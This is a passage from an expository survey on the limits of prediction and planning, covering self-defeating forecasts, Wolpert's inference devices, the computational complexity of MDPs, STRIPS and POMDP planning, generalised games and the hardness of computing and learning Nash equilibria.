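Ismael argues that determinism doesn't imply that a perfect predictor could exist inside the universe. The past events such a predictor knows about, however many, determine the next event only if nothing else exists that could interfere. In relativity, influences can also arrive from places whose present state no one here can yet know. For example, light from the Sun takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth, so nobody on Earth can have seen a solar flare that began five minutes ago.

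Garrett and Joaquin (2021) reply in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability* that the puzzle doesn't require us to deny that a perfect predictor could exist. They point out that nobody can correctly predict that you will eat eggs tomorrow if hearing the prediction will make you choose something else. They are right that this is enough to explain the box. But Ismael has identified a separate limit on the data available to a predictor, which would remain even if nobody built such a box.

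Victor Gijsbers argued in 2023 that the puzzle comes from the halting theorem. According to Takács, Gijsbers holds that the puzzle arises even if the predictor doesn't announce its prediction and isn't part of the universe it predicts. If a device can run the predictor's method and then do the opposite, the method fails even for an observer outside the universe. Rummens replied in 2024 that this is an artificial mathematical construction with no bearing on physical agents, but Takács sides with Gijsbers.

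A deadline weakens Gijsbers's argument. If the device must act by noon, an outside observer can simulate it up to noon, however long that takes. The device can't finish the same simulation of itself in time to act, because that would take more steps than it has. The time hierarchy theorem relies on a similar difference in running time. Syrakos (2024), in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, also disputes the claim that the puzzle makes a deterministic universe fundamentally unpredictable.

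### Wolpert's inference devices

Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) gives a more general treatment, building on work he published in 2001. He starts with the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device consists of two functions on that set. The setup function, X, gives the device's configuration in each history, including the question it has to answer. The conclusion function, Y, gives its yes-or-no answer.

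The device infers a quantity if it can reliably answer every question of the form "Does the quantity have this value?" For each value, there must be a setup that makes the answer correct in every history where the device has that setup. The definition covers observation and memory as well as prediction, because it places no restriction on when the device answers.

Wolpert proves that for every device there is some yes-or-no quantity it can't infer. One such quantity is the opposite of the device's own answer. To infer it, the device would have to answer a question equivalent to "Will your answer to this question be no?" Both yes and no would be wrong, so the device would fail even if its program contained the correct answer.

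Another of his theorems concerns two devices that try to infer each other's answers. Wolpert calls devices distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other. No two distinguishable devices can infer each other:

1. Suppose that they could. Set up the first device to answer "Will the second device say yes?" Its answer must match the second device's answer.
2. Set up the second device to answer "Will the first device say no?" Its answer must be the opposite of the first device's answer.
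3. Because the devices are distinguishable, some possible history contains both setups. In that history the two answers would have to be both the same and different, which is impossible.

So at least one of the devices can't reliably predict the other. Wolpert also defines a stronger relation, in which one device can infer another's answer for every setup the other might have. No two devices can infer each other in this stronger sense, whether or not they are distinguishable.

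These results require only that the device is part of the universe whose history it is trying to infer. They don't depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of light, and they would hold even for a computer that could solve the halting problem. Adding more predictors doesn't help. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) considers a second predictor built to handle the question the first one gets wrong, and an overseer that chooses between them. The whole group is itself a single inference device, so the theorem applies to it too.

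Wolpert says that the limits are "often" not relevant, because people usually care about particular quantities. For any one quantity that can take at least two values, some device in his mathematical sense can infer it. The theorems therefore don't rule out predicting any particular external event, although this doesn't show that anyone could build the device. They rule out a device that is guaranteed to be right about everything, but give little information about how often a good forecaster will be wrong.

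### Why a complete model doesn't fit

Thomas Breuer proved a related limit on measurement in 1995. As *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) states it, an observer can't tell two states of a whole system apart if they are identical in the part that makes up the observer. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* notes that the theorem covers both classical and quantum measurement.

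An observer can't record its own complete state, because its memory is only part of it and has fewer possible states than the whole. Suppose, for example, that a room can be in any of 2^1000 states and a notebook in the room can hold 100 bits. The notebook has only 2^100 possible contents, so each must stand for 2^900 states of the room on average. Someone outside the room with a larger notebook might be able to record its complete state.

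Simulating the world faster than it runs is even harder. Suppose a computer held a complete model of a world that included the computer, and ran it at twice the world's speed. After one hour, its memory would contain the state of the world at hour two. That state would include the computer's own memory at hour two, which would contain the state at hour four, and so on. The computer's finite memory at hour one would therefore have to hold the entire future, which is possible only if the world is regular enough to compress.

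A computer can still calculate what part of the world will do before it happens, using a summary that leaves out most of the detail. Astronomers predict Jupiter's position without modelling their own computers, whose gravitational pull on Jupiter is far too small to matter. Rummens and Cuypers point out that a predictor is never completely separate from the system it predicts, but for many purposes the separation is good enough.

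### Three ways round the problem

Keeping a forecast private can stop it from defeating itself. This works with the box, but people can often infer a forecast from what the forecaster does. In one of Scriven's examples, an insurer refuses to cover a driver with a bad record. The driver learns from the refusal that the insurer expects another accident, and may take more care and avoid one. Because using secret information about an opponent may reveal it, Scriven advises a forecaster to save it until there is a great deal to gain.

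Another way is to predict only probabilities. Suppose a more elaborate box reads the announced probability of red, flashes green if it is at least 50%, and flashes red otherwise. The best announcement is then 50%, which gets a Brier score of 0.5, whereas 60% gets a worse 0.72. The forecaster avoids a confident mistake but tells nobody anything useful. Scriven adds that people can also falsify statistical forecasts by changing how often they make each choice.

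The third way is to find a fixed point, a forecast that remains true after people hear it. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that correct public forecasts can exist even when people react to them. Herbert Simon studied the same problem in elections.

Suppose a candidate would win 55% of the vote if nobody published a poll. Some supporters stay at home when victory looks safe, so each percentage point above 50 in the published forecast costs the candidate half a point. A forecast of 55% would reduce the result to 52.5% and prove wrong. A forecast of p is correct if

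p = 55 − 0.5(p − 50),

which gives p = 53.3%. The pollster can publish that figure, and voters' reactions will make it true.

A fixed point always exists if the result changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes. A forecast of 0% can't be too high and one of 100% can't be too low, so some forecast from 0% to 100% must be exactly right.

Scriven objects that voters' reactions may jump at 50%, where the predicted winner changes. Suppose the candidate would get 55% of the vote, but 8% of all voters switch to the opponent if a forecast shows the candidate winning. Any forecast above 50% then produces a result of 47%, and any other forecast produces 55%, so no forecast is correct. If only 3% switch, a forecast of 52% would be correct. The pollster also has to know how voters would behave without a forecast and how they would react to each possible forecast. According to Scriven, a single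 rich voter who learned the same facts could spoil the prediction.

### How much strategic foresight survives

The counterpredictive argument applies only when a forecast affects the event it describes. Ismael notes that forecasters can almost entirely ignore this effect when they predict tides or Oscar winners. The effect is much stronger in elections and stock markets, where people act on one another's predictions. Even there, an accurate forecast may exist unless somebody has both the means and the motive to make it wrong.

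A planner may also be able to control something even when it can't announce a correct prediction of it. Anyone who wants the box to flash red can enter the false prediction "green". Ismael also describes a helpful kind of feedback, in which a decision resembles a self-fulfilling prediction, so planners can settle part of the future by choosing what to do.

Plans often depend on outcomes rather than on every step towards them. *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of an observer who can expect the chess champion Garry Kasparov to win without being able to predict his moves. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport can be confident of getting there without knowing each turn the friend will take.

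The loss is greatest when an opponent benefits from being unpredictable. In Scriven's Cold War example, a country has a 75% chance of stopping a nuclear attack if it concentrates its defences on the right city. If the attacker is equally likely to choose either of two cities, the chance of a successful defence is 37.5%. With five equally likely targets, it falls to 15%. The defenders can still calculate these odds and choose the best defence, but better forecasting won't help them if the attacker chooses at random.

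## How hard is it to plan well?

A planner that can predict the result of every action still has to find a good sequence of actions. With ten choices at each step, there are 10^20 possible sequences of 20 steps. Some planning problems have enough structure that a computer doesn't need to search through every sequence. Others are much harder, and the difficulty rises with each realistic feature that theorists add.

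### Seeing everything

The easiest standard case with uncertainty is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a list of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads to each possible next state, and a reward for each action. The planner always knows the current state and tries to maximize the expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon.

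A computer can solve an MDP by working backward. With one step left, the best action is the one with the largest immediate reward. With two steps left, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to, which the computer has just calculated. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 3 and leaves the state unchanged. A risky action gives no immediate reward, but has a 50% chance of leading to a state worth 10 and otherwise leads to a state worth 0. With two steps left, the safe action is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and the risky one is worth 5, so the safe action is better.

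With 1,000 states and ten actions, each step back involves at most ten million transitions, so a horizon of 100 steps takes about a billion operations. In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that the problem is P-complete, so parallel computers probably can't speed it up dramatically. They can if each action has only one possible result in a given state.

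### Short descriptions of large worlds

An MDP lists every state, which is impractical for most real problems, so planning programs usually describe the world by facts instead. In STRIPS, a planning language from 1971, a problem consists of yes/no facts, a starting state, a goal and actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the planner can use it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

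*The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994) gives an example with three blocks. Block C starts on A, A and B start on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Describing the problem takes 12 facts, such as "A is on B" and "nothing is on C", and 18 actions. Moving C from A to the table requires that C is on A and nothing is on C. The move makes "C is on the table" and "nothing is on A" true, and "C is on A" false. The planner can then put B on C and A on B.

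A hundred yes/no facts can combine in 2^100 ways, or about 10^30 states. Working backward through every state still takes time polynomial in the number of states, but that number grows exponentially with the length of the description. Bäckström and Jonsson (2016), in *Upper and Lower Time and Space Bounds for Planning*, calculate that a standard search for the shortest plan takes up to about 4^v steps for v facts.

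Bylander proved that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has any plan at all is PSPACE-complete. The problem is in PSPACE because an algorithm can search for a very long plan without storing it. With n facts, the shortest plan has fewer than 2^n steps, since a longer one would visit some state twice and could be shortened by removing the loop. The algorithm tries each state as a possible midpoint, then checks each half of the plan the same way. For 100 facts, the halving goes about 100 levels deep and the algorithm stores roughly one state per level, so the states take up little more than a kilobyte, but the running time is astronomical.

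To prove that the problem is as hard as anything in PSPACE, Bylander used facts to describe a Turing machine's memory, such as "cell 5 contains a 1" and "the head is at cell 5". A few actions carry out each of the machine's rules at each cell. The goal is for the machine to accept its input, so a plan exists exactly when the machine accepts. If the machine is deterministic, the planner has no real choices to make, and the only difficulty is finding out whether the machine accepts.

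The general problem remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects. It becomes NP-complete if no action makes a fact false, because the planner never has to redo earlier work and so the shortest plan has at most n actions. If actions have no preconditions, the problem is in P.

Nobody has proved that P differs from PSPACE, so STRIPS planning is only believed to be intractable.

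### Hidden information

In a partially observable MDP, or POMDP, the planner doesn't see the state. It receives an observation at each step, such as a noisy sensor reading, and has to act on everything it has observed so far. With two possible observations per step, there are about a million possible histories after 20 steps, and each may require a different action.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this problem is PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon, even when the description lists every state. They also showed that a planner probably can't carry out the best policy using only polynomial time and memory as it acts, even after unlimited advance computation.

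If the planner gets no observations, the problem is only NP-complete. Such a planner usually does worse than one with sensors, but its plan is a single list of actions, which a computer can check by updating the probability of each state after each action.

Without a limit on the number of steps, even the blind planner's problem is undecidable. In *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved that no algorithm can always determine whether some plan succeeds with probability above a given threshold. They adapted a theorem that no algorithm can always determine whether some string makes a probabilistic finite automaton accept with probability above a threshold. Such an automaton moves at random among finitely many states as it reads a string. A plan corresponds to a string in which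 each symbol stands for an action.

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) points out that nobody can set a limit in advance on how long a successful plan may be. In STRIPS, the finite number of states sets such a limit. In the paper's setting, the world also has finitely many states, but the planner works with the probability of being in each. Those probabilities can take infinitely many values, so the planner may never return to the same beliefs.

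Discounting future rewards makes this much less of an obstacle. If each step's reward counts 5% less than the one before, everything after the first 200 steps makes up less than 0.004% of the largest possible total. A planner can ignore those later steps and solve a 200-step problem instead, which is decidable but may still take far too long to solve. Madani and colleagues proved that, even with discounting, it is undecidable whether the best policy reaches an exact threshold, but few planners need to know that.

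Limiting the planner's memory can also make planning easier. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) is about whether policies with a small memory can reach a goal with probability as close to 1 as desired.

### Several agents with separate observations

Suppose two robots have to push a box together, but each sees only what its own camera shows. Even though they share a goal, choosing their policies is harder than choosing a policy for one robot that receives both cameras' pictures.

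*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) proved that planning for two such agents is NEXP-complete when the horizon is shorter than the number of states. NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. It is like NP, except that the solution may be exponentially long. Theorists have proved that NEXP is larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve this planning problem. If NEXP is also larger than EXPTIME, as most theorists believe, even exponential time isn't enough in the worst case.

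The proof uses a puzzle about tiling a square floor, in which only certain types of tile may be next to each other. Writing the length of the floor's side in binary takes only about 50 digits for a floor with 2^100 squares. Bernstein and colleagues turn the puzzle into a task for two agents. The environment picks two squares at random and tells each agent one of them. Each agent then names a tile for its square. They lose points if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that don't fit together for neighbouring squares.

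A single agent that knew both squares could name two tiles that fit. The two agents can't communicate, so they can be sure of avoiding a penalty only if they have agreed in advance on a valid tiling of the whole floor. Deciding whether they can always avoid a penalty is therefore as hard as deciding whether a valid tiling exists, which was already known to be NEXP-complete.

Not every team problem is this hard. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) identifies classes of team problems whose complexity ranges from NEXP down to P, and gives polynomial-time algorithms for two useful kinds. Letting the agents communicate did not change the worst-case complexity of any class studied.

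### Games on boards of any size

An opponent also makes planning harder, because a winning strategy must include a response to every move the opponent might make, whereas a plan for one agent can be a single path to the goal.

Theorists can't apply their usual methods to ordinary chess, because it has only one board size. The number of positions is finite, so in principle a program could look up the best move for any position in an enormous table, in a fixed amount of time. To study how the amount of computation needed grows with board size, theorists use generalised games, in which the board has n by n squares and the number of pieces grows with n.

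*Computing a perfect strategy for n×n chess requires time exponential in n* (Fraenkel and Lichtenstein, 1981) proves that deciding whether White can force a win is EXPTIME-complete and therefore outside P. The proof relies on games that can last exponentially many moves. If a version of the 50-move rule limits games to a polynomial number of moves, the problem is in PSPACE, and nobody has proved that any problem in PSPACE is outside P.

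Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) proved that generalised Go is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. In 1983 J. M. Robson proved that it is EXPTIME-complete under the basic ko rule, which forbids only the immediate recapture of a single stone.

These results don't show that perfect play is difficult on the ordinary 8 by 8 chessboard or 19 by 19 Go board, and neither does the huge number of possible games. Fraenkel later made the point about the number of games with nim, in which players take turns removing objects from one of several heaps and whoever takes the last object wins. A moderately large game of nim has more possible moves than chess but a very easy winning strategy. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above the other, the player to move is losing exactly when every column contains an even number of 1s. With heaps of 3, 5 and 7, the last column has three 1s, so the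 first player can win by reducing the 7 to 6. Nobody has found a rule like this for chess, but the theorem about n by n boards doesn't rule one out for n = 8.

These worst-case results also don't show that any particular position is hard, even on a large board. A player can use whatever is special about the position, such as a forced checkmate in three moves.

### A card game that runs a computer

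The popular card game Magic: The Gathering, in which two players cast spells and create creatures, needs no generalisation because its rules set no limit on how much can be in play. In *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete*, Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) built a position that runs a universal Turing machine with two states and 18 symbols. One player, Alice, wins if and only if the machine halts.

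Each cell of the machine's tape is a creature, and the creature's type, such as Elf or Rhino, represents the symbol in the cell. A creature dies when its toughness falls to zero. The creature under the machine's head has toughness 2, its neighbours have 3, the next ones have 4, and so on. Green creatures are to the left of the head, and white ones are to the right. The machine then works as follows:

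1. To read a cell, Alice casts a spell that reduces every creature's toughness by 2 for one turn. Only the creature under the head dies.
2. To write a symbol, a card already in play responds to the death. One such card, for example, creates a white Sliver with toughness 2 whenever an Aetherborn dies. There are 36 of these cards, one for each combination of state and symbol.
3. The new creature's colour determines which way the head moves. If it is white, the next spells raise the toughness of every white creature by 1 and lower that of every green creature by 1. The Sliver now has toughness 3, and the green creature that had 3 now has 2, so the head has moved one cell to the left.
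4. To halt, one of the 36 cards creates a blue creature. Alice then has creatures of all five colours, so a spell that she has to cast two turns later wins her the game.

If the machine never halts, the game repeats these steps forever, and the rules make it a draw. An algorithm that could always determine who wins would therefore solve the halting problem. The cards fit into a legal 60-card tournament deck, but a player would have to set up the position deliberately.

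Neither player has any choices once the machine starts, so the difficulty doesn't come from strategy. *Magic: the Gathering is as Hard as Arithmetic* (2020) compares such positions to Conway's Game of Life, which has no players. Churchill and colleagues suspect that playing Magic perfectly is much harder still.

### Good plans and best plans

A planner often needs only a plan that works, not the shortest one. For STRIPS problems in general, finding any plan and finding the shortest are both PSPACE-complete, but for many particular kinds of problem, finding any plan is much easier.

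Finding the shortest plan for stacking blocks into required towers is NP-hard, but a simple method finds a plan at most twice as long. The planner leaves alone the blocks that are already in their final places, puts the rest on the table, and then builds the towers from the bottom up. This moves each of the remaining blocks at most twice, and any plan has to move each of them at least once.

*New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* (Helmert, 2006) analysed ten kinds of problem from two international competitions for planning programs. In five of them, including transporting goods and scheduling satellite observations, a program can find a plan in polynomial time by dealing with one goal at a time, but finding the shortest plan is NP-hard. A delivery planner, for instance, can plan a separate trip for every package, but to make as few trips as possible it has to work out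 which deliveries to combine.

In other cases, finding any plan at all is hard. Helmert proved that directing aircraft around an airport is PSPACE-complete when safety rules stop them from occupying neighbouring stretches of taxiway. The proof converts sliding-token puzzles into airports. In some of these airports, even the shortest plan has exponentially many moves, so no computer could write it out quickly. Some of the competition's problems used realistic data from Munich Airport, but Helmert's result doesn't imply that Munich's layout is hard.

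Problems also vary in how close a fast method can get to the best plan. Helmert, Mattmüller and Röger (2006), in *Approximation Properties of Planning Benchmarks*, classified the problems from the first four competitions by how well a planner can approximate the shortest plan. *How Good is Almost Perfect?* uses that work to show that, for any of these kinds of problem where finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, P would equal NP if a polynomial-time method could always estimate the number of steps remaining to within a fixed margin, such as three steps. With blocks, a planner can quickly find a plan at most twice as long as necessary, but it probably has no fast way to estimate the length of the shortest plan to within three moves in every case.

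The theorems about chess and Go also concern perfection, in this case deciding with certainty who can force a win. They don't limit how good a move a player can find in a reasonable time. A player can win without solving the game by choosing better moves than an opponent who can't solve it either. Chess programs have been beating world champions since the 1990s, although nobody knows whether White can force a win from the starting position.

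## Can rational opponents be predicted?

Unlike chess players, who see each move before replying, firms setting prices, bidders making sealed offers and armies choosing targets often have to act without seeing their rivals' choices, so each must predict what the others will do. Game theorists usually predict that the players will reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

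In the game of matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One player, the matcher, wins if the sides are the same, and the other wins if they differ. Each entry gives the matcher's payoff and then the other player's.

| | Other shows heads | Other shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher shows heads | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Matcher shows tails | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Whichever sides the players show, the loser would have won by showing the other side, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. The only equilibrium is for each player to choose between the two sides at random with equal probability. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if the players may randomise.

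If the matcher instead gets 2 for matching on heads and nothing else changes, the matcher still shows heads half the time in equilibrium, but the other player switches to showing heads only one time in three. The matcher then expects 2 × 1/3 from heads and 1 × 2/3 from tails, so neither is better. To forecast one player from the theory, a planner has to know both players' payoffs and solve for both strategies together.

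### Following a path to an equilibrium

Nash's proof gives no quick way to find an equilibrium. Theorists measure how hard it is to find one by comparing the task with a path-following problem called END-OF-LINE. The problem uses a network with 2^n points, one for each string of n binary digits. At most one arrow leads into each point and at most one leads out, so the network consists of separate paths and loops. Given any point, two short programs compute the next point and the previous one. The point 00…0 starts a path, and the task is to find any other point where a path starts or ends.

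Such a point must exist. The path from 00…0 can't go on forever, because the network is finite, and it can't run into itself, because some point would then have two arrows leading in. But with 100 digits the path may have about 10^30 steps, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always finds an end. In 1994 Christos Papadimitriou defined the class PPAD, which contains the problems that reduce to END-OF-LINE.

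Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is in PPAD because of an algorithm that Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published in 1964. It starts from an artificial point at which nobody plays anything, then changes which actions are in use, one action at a time, with each change determining the next. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (Kontogiannis, Panageas et al., 2026) explains that these steps form paths whose ends are the artificial point and the game's equilibria. The algorithm always reaches an equilibrium, but in some games it takes exponentially many steps.

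Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved the converse, that one can turn any END-OF-LINE problem into a game whose equilibria give a solution. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng then proved that two-player games are enough, so finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for two players.

PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-completeness. Every game has an equilibrium, so deciding whether one exists is trivial, and the usual NP-hardness proofs don't apply. Kothari and Mehta, in *Sum-of-Squares meets Nash*, note that finding an equilibrium can't be NP-hard unless NP equals coNP. Most theorists doubt that NP equals coNP, because every unsatisfiable formula would then have a short proof that it is unsatisfiable. PPAD problems could turn out to be easy even if NP-complete problems are hard.

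Some related questions are NP-hard, including whether a game has more than one equilibrium. A forecaster may need to know this, because if a game has several equilibria, the definition of equilibrium alone doesn't determine which one the players will choose.

### Settling for an approximate equilibrium

Real players may not bother to change strategy for a tiny gain. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an ε-approximate equilibrium is one in which no player can gain more than ε by changing alone. In 2003 Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta found a way to compute one that works like an opinion poll:

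1. Take any exact equilibrium of a two-player game with n actions each, and draw k actions at random from each player's strategy.
2. Replace each strategy with one that chooses evenly among the k draws. An action's average payoff against this sample differs from its payoff against the original strategy by roughly 1/√k.
3. The sample has to be accurate for all n of the opponent's actions at once. A k of about log n/ε² is enough.
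4. So some pair of lists, each with only k actions, gives an ε-approximate equilibrium. The algorithm tries every pair and checks each one.

Only the proof uses the exact equilibrium, so the algorithm can run without it. Its running time is about n^(log n/ε²), up to a constant factor in the exponent. For a fixed ε, this grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than 2^n. The algorithm is still impractical for large games. With 1,000 actions and an ε of 0.1, log n/ε² is about 700, and the number of possible lists has hundreds of digits.

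A much faster method probably doesn't exist. Rubinstein (2017), in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria*, summarises a 2016 proof that, for some fixed ε, any algorithm needs time n^(log n), with a slightly smaller exponent. The proof assumes "ETH for PPAD", which holds that END-OF-LINE takes nearly exponential time. That assumption is related to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which an OpenAI model refuted in October 2026, so it is less secure than when Rubinstein wrote.

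Rubinstein's bound left open how the running time grows as ε shrinks. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) showed that the exponent in the running time must grow almost as fast as log n/ε², whereas earlier techniques gave only log n/ε. Halving the permitted error therefore roughly quadruples the exponent. The results, which Golowich generated with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, depend on Rubinstein's assumption and a further conjecture about PPAD.

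Earlier proofs of this kind encoded a hard problem with m parts as a game where each action sets the values of a block of k parts. Two such blocks share only about k²/m connections, so the payoffs depend only slightly on the hard problem. Golowich gives one player large blocks and the other small ones, and uses a compact code for the large blocks to limit the number of actions.

Kothari and Mehta give evidence that doesn't rely on such assumptions. They consider algorithms that get information about a game only from a simplified version of its equilibrium conditions, but can test any number of candidate equilibria. To find an approximate equilibrium, such an algorithm needs either about n^(log n) time to solve the simplified version or about n^(log n) candidates. The sampling algorithm fits this description, but an algorithm that used the payoffs more directly might not.

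### Games in which no forecast is needed

Equilibria are easy to find in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose an attacker chooses between a large depot worth 2 and a small one worth 1, and a defender can guard only one. The attacker gains the depot's value if it is unguarded and nothing otherwise. If the defender guards the large depot with probability 2/3 and the small one otherwise, the attacker gains an average of 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 from attacking the large depot and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 from attacking the small one. The defender therefore loses 2/3 on average either way.

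This guarantee requires no forecast of the attacker and holds even if the attacker knows the defender's probabilities. In larger games, a computer can find the probabilities that minimise v, the most the defender can lose on average. Each possible attack adds the condition that its average gain is at most v. These conditions are linear, so linear programming finds the best strategy in polynomial time. Programs that play two-player poker at a superhuman level build on the same principle.

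A defender using the safe strategy doesn't take advantage of the attacker's mistakes. If the attacker always chooses the small depot, a defender who notices can stop every attack, but one who keeps to the safe strategy still loses 2/3 on average.

Three-player zero-sum games are as hard as any other games, because adding a player who has no choices and whose payoff makes the total zero turns any two-player game into a three-player zero-sum game.

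Another kind of equilibrium, the correlated equilibrium, is easy to compute in any game whose payoffs are listed in a table. The players receive signals about what to do, and none gains by disobeying. At a traffic light, for example, a driver who sees green does best to go because the other driver sees red and will stop. The conditions for a correlated equilibrium are linear in the probabilities of the joint outcomes, so linear programming can find one here too.

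Players can also approach a similar state without a traffic light. A player has "no regret" if, in the long run, their average payoff is at least what the best single action would have given them. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) recalls that when everyone learns with no regret, their average play converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a weaker condition, under which nobody gains by ignoring the signals and always choosing the same action. Because it describes average play, it may not help much in predicting what anyone will do next.

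In Markov games, where actions also affect the situations players face later, independent learning is harder. Yorulmaz and colleagues prove that, assuming ETH for PPAD, independent learners cannot reach even a coarse correlated equilibrium to high accuracy in polynomial time. Their algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time, which grows roughly like n^(log n).

### Can players learn to predict each other?

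Players who can't calculate an equilibrium might still reach one through experience. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who start with probabilities for their opponents' possible strategies, update them after every round, and always choose what seems best. They proved that if these beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others are using, the players learn to predict one another. Their play then comes close to a Nash equilibrium.

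The grain of truth is hard to guarantee. Suppose each player in repeated matching pennies believes the other is repeating some fixed pattern. The best response is to watch until the pattern is clear and then exploit it. But a player who does this isn't repeating a fixed pattern, so each is using a strategy the other had ruled out. If they widen their beliefs to include pattern-watchers, the best response may be a strategy that tricks pattern-watchers, which their widened beliefs still exclude.

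Nachbar (1997) proved in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* that this happens in many repeated games. The theorem requires the players' beliefs to be diverse, which roughly means that a player who thinks a strategy is possible must also allow for simple variations, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. If both players choose what is best given their beliefs, each uses a strategy that the other was certain would not occur. Nachbar (2003) generalised the result in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*.

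Thomas Norman argues in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* (2022) that the theorem's learning requirement is too strong. Norman shows that players only have to be able to learn optimal play, not every strategy they consider possible. Under this weaker requirement, rational players can learn an equilibrium in an important class of games that includes coordination games, where players benefit from making matching choices.

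Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different obstacle in 2001 by adding a small random amount to each payoff in games such as matching pennies. A rational player randomises only if heads and tails seem exactly equally good, and the probability of that after the random change is zero. Both players therefore make definite choices. If they could predict each other, the one about to lose would switch, so they must either fail to predict each other or fail to act on their predictions.

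*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), by Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, avoids these obstacles with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Will this program output heads with probability above 50%?" The program may itself consult the oracle. A program that asks this question about itself and then does the opposite would make any definite answer wrong, as the counterpredictive box does. But the oracle may answer at random when the probability is exactly 50%. If it does, the program outputs heads half the time, so the probability is 50%, as a random answer requires.

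Programs with this oracle can compute every ordinary computable strategy. They can also compute a player's best response when the player is uncertain which oracle-computable strategies the others are using. Players can therefore hold beliefs that cover one another's reasoning without an infinite regress.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completes the proof that such players approach a Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game. Nachbar's theorem does not apply to this solution because it requires a non-random strategy resembling each random one, and the solution does not meet that condition. Foster and Young's argument fails because the players can't consider arbitrary changes in the payoffs, and because the oracle's answers can make heads and tails seem exactly equally good.

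Wyeth and colleagues also cover players who don't know the game. Each player picks a possible world at random, weighted by the probability the player currently assigns it, acts for a while as if it were the true one, and then picks again. The chance that each player's strategy is close to the best response tends to 1.

No ordinary program can compute the oracle's final answers. Wyeth and colleagues use a limit-computable version, which means that a program can produce better and better approximations, but there is no way to compute how close they are. All the players must also share the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues find hard to justify, except perhaps for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a related construction for agents that model a universe containing themselves.

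Rational players can in principle learn to predict each other, but only in a limited sense. In matching pennies, players who care mainly about the next round learn that their opponent will show each side of the coin with a probability close to 50%, but they can't tell which side it will be.

### Learning rules that never settle

Kalai and Lehrer's players keep track of the whole history of the game. Simpler learning rules use only the players' current strategies and adjust them, for example by making successful actions more likely. Many such rules, including the one Nash used in his 1950 proof, make the strategies cycle in some games.

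In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) proved that no continuous rule for adjusting players' strategies converges to the equilibria of every game. Their example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed loop with six straight sides. The space of all strategy pairs is a solid shape without holes. Carrying every starting point smoothly onto the loop would be like shrinking a drumhead onto its rim without tearing it, which is impossible. So from some starting points the players must cycle, settle somewhere that is not an equilibrium, or move away from an equilibrium.

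The theorem doesn't cover rules that use chance or memory, and Milionis and colleagues note that some random rules do reach approximate equilibria. The theorem also relies on a strict definition of convergence and on a degenerate game, meaning one with numerical coincidences that almost any small change to the payoffs would remove.

*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) shows that every nondegenerate game has a learning rule that converges to a Nash equilibrium. The simplest such rule is to choose one equilibrium and move straight toward it. But the players have to find that equilibrium before they start, which takes exponential time with known methods.

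Biggar and colleagues prove that a computer can quickly check whether a given line contains an equilibrium. Each step points along a line to the chosen equilibrium, so any fast way to calculate the steps would also make it possible to find equilibria quickly. They conjecture that, unless P equals PPAD, any rule that converges in every game must have steps that are hard to compute. The conjecture is still open, because a rule might have steps that are easy to compute but need exponentially many of them.

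### Two readings of the hardness results

These results show that working out what rational play would be can take too long. This doesn't necessarily make rational opponents unpredictable, because they face the same difficulty. Rubinstein argues that if a specially designed algorithm can't find an equilibrium, selfish players are even less likely to reach one on their own, which casts doubt on equilibrium as a description of behaviour.

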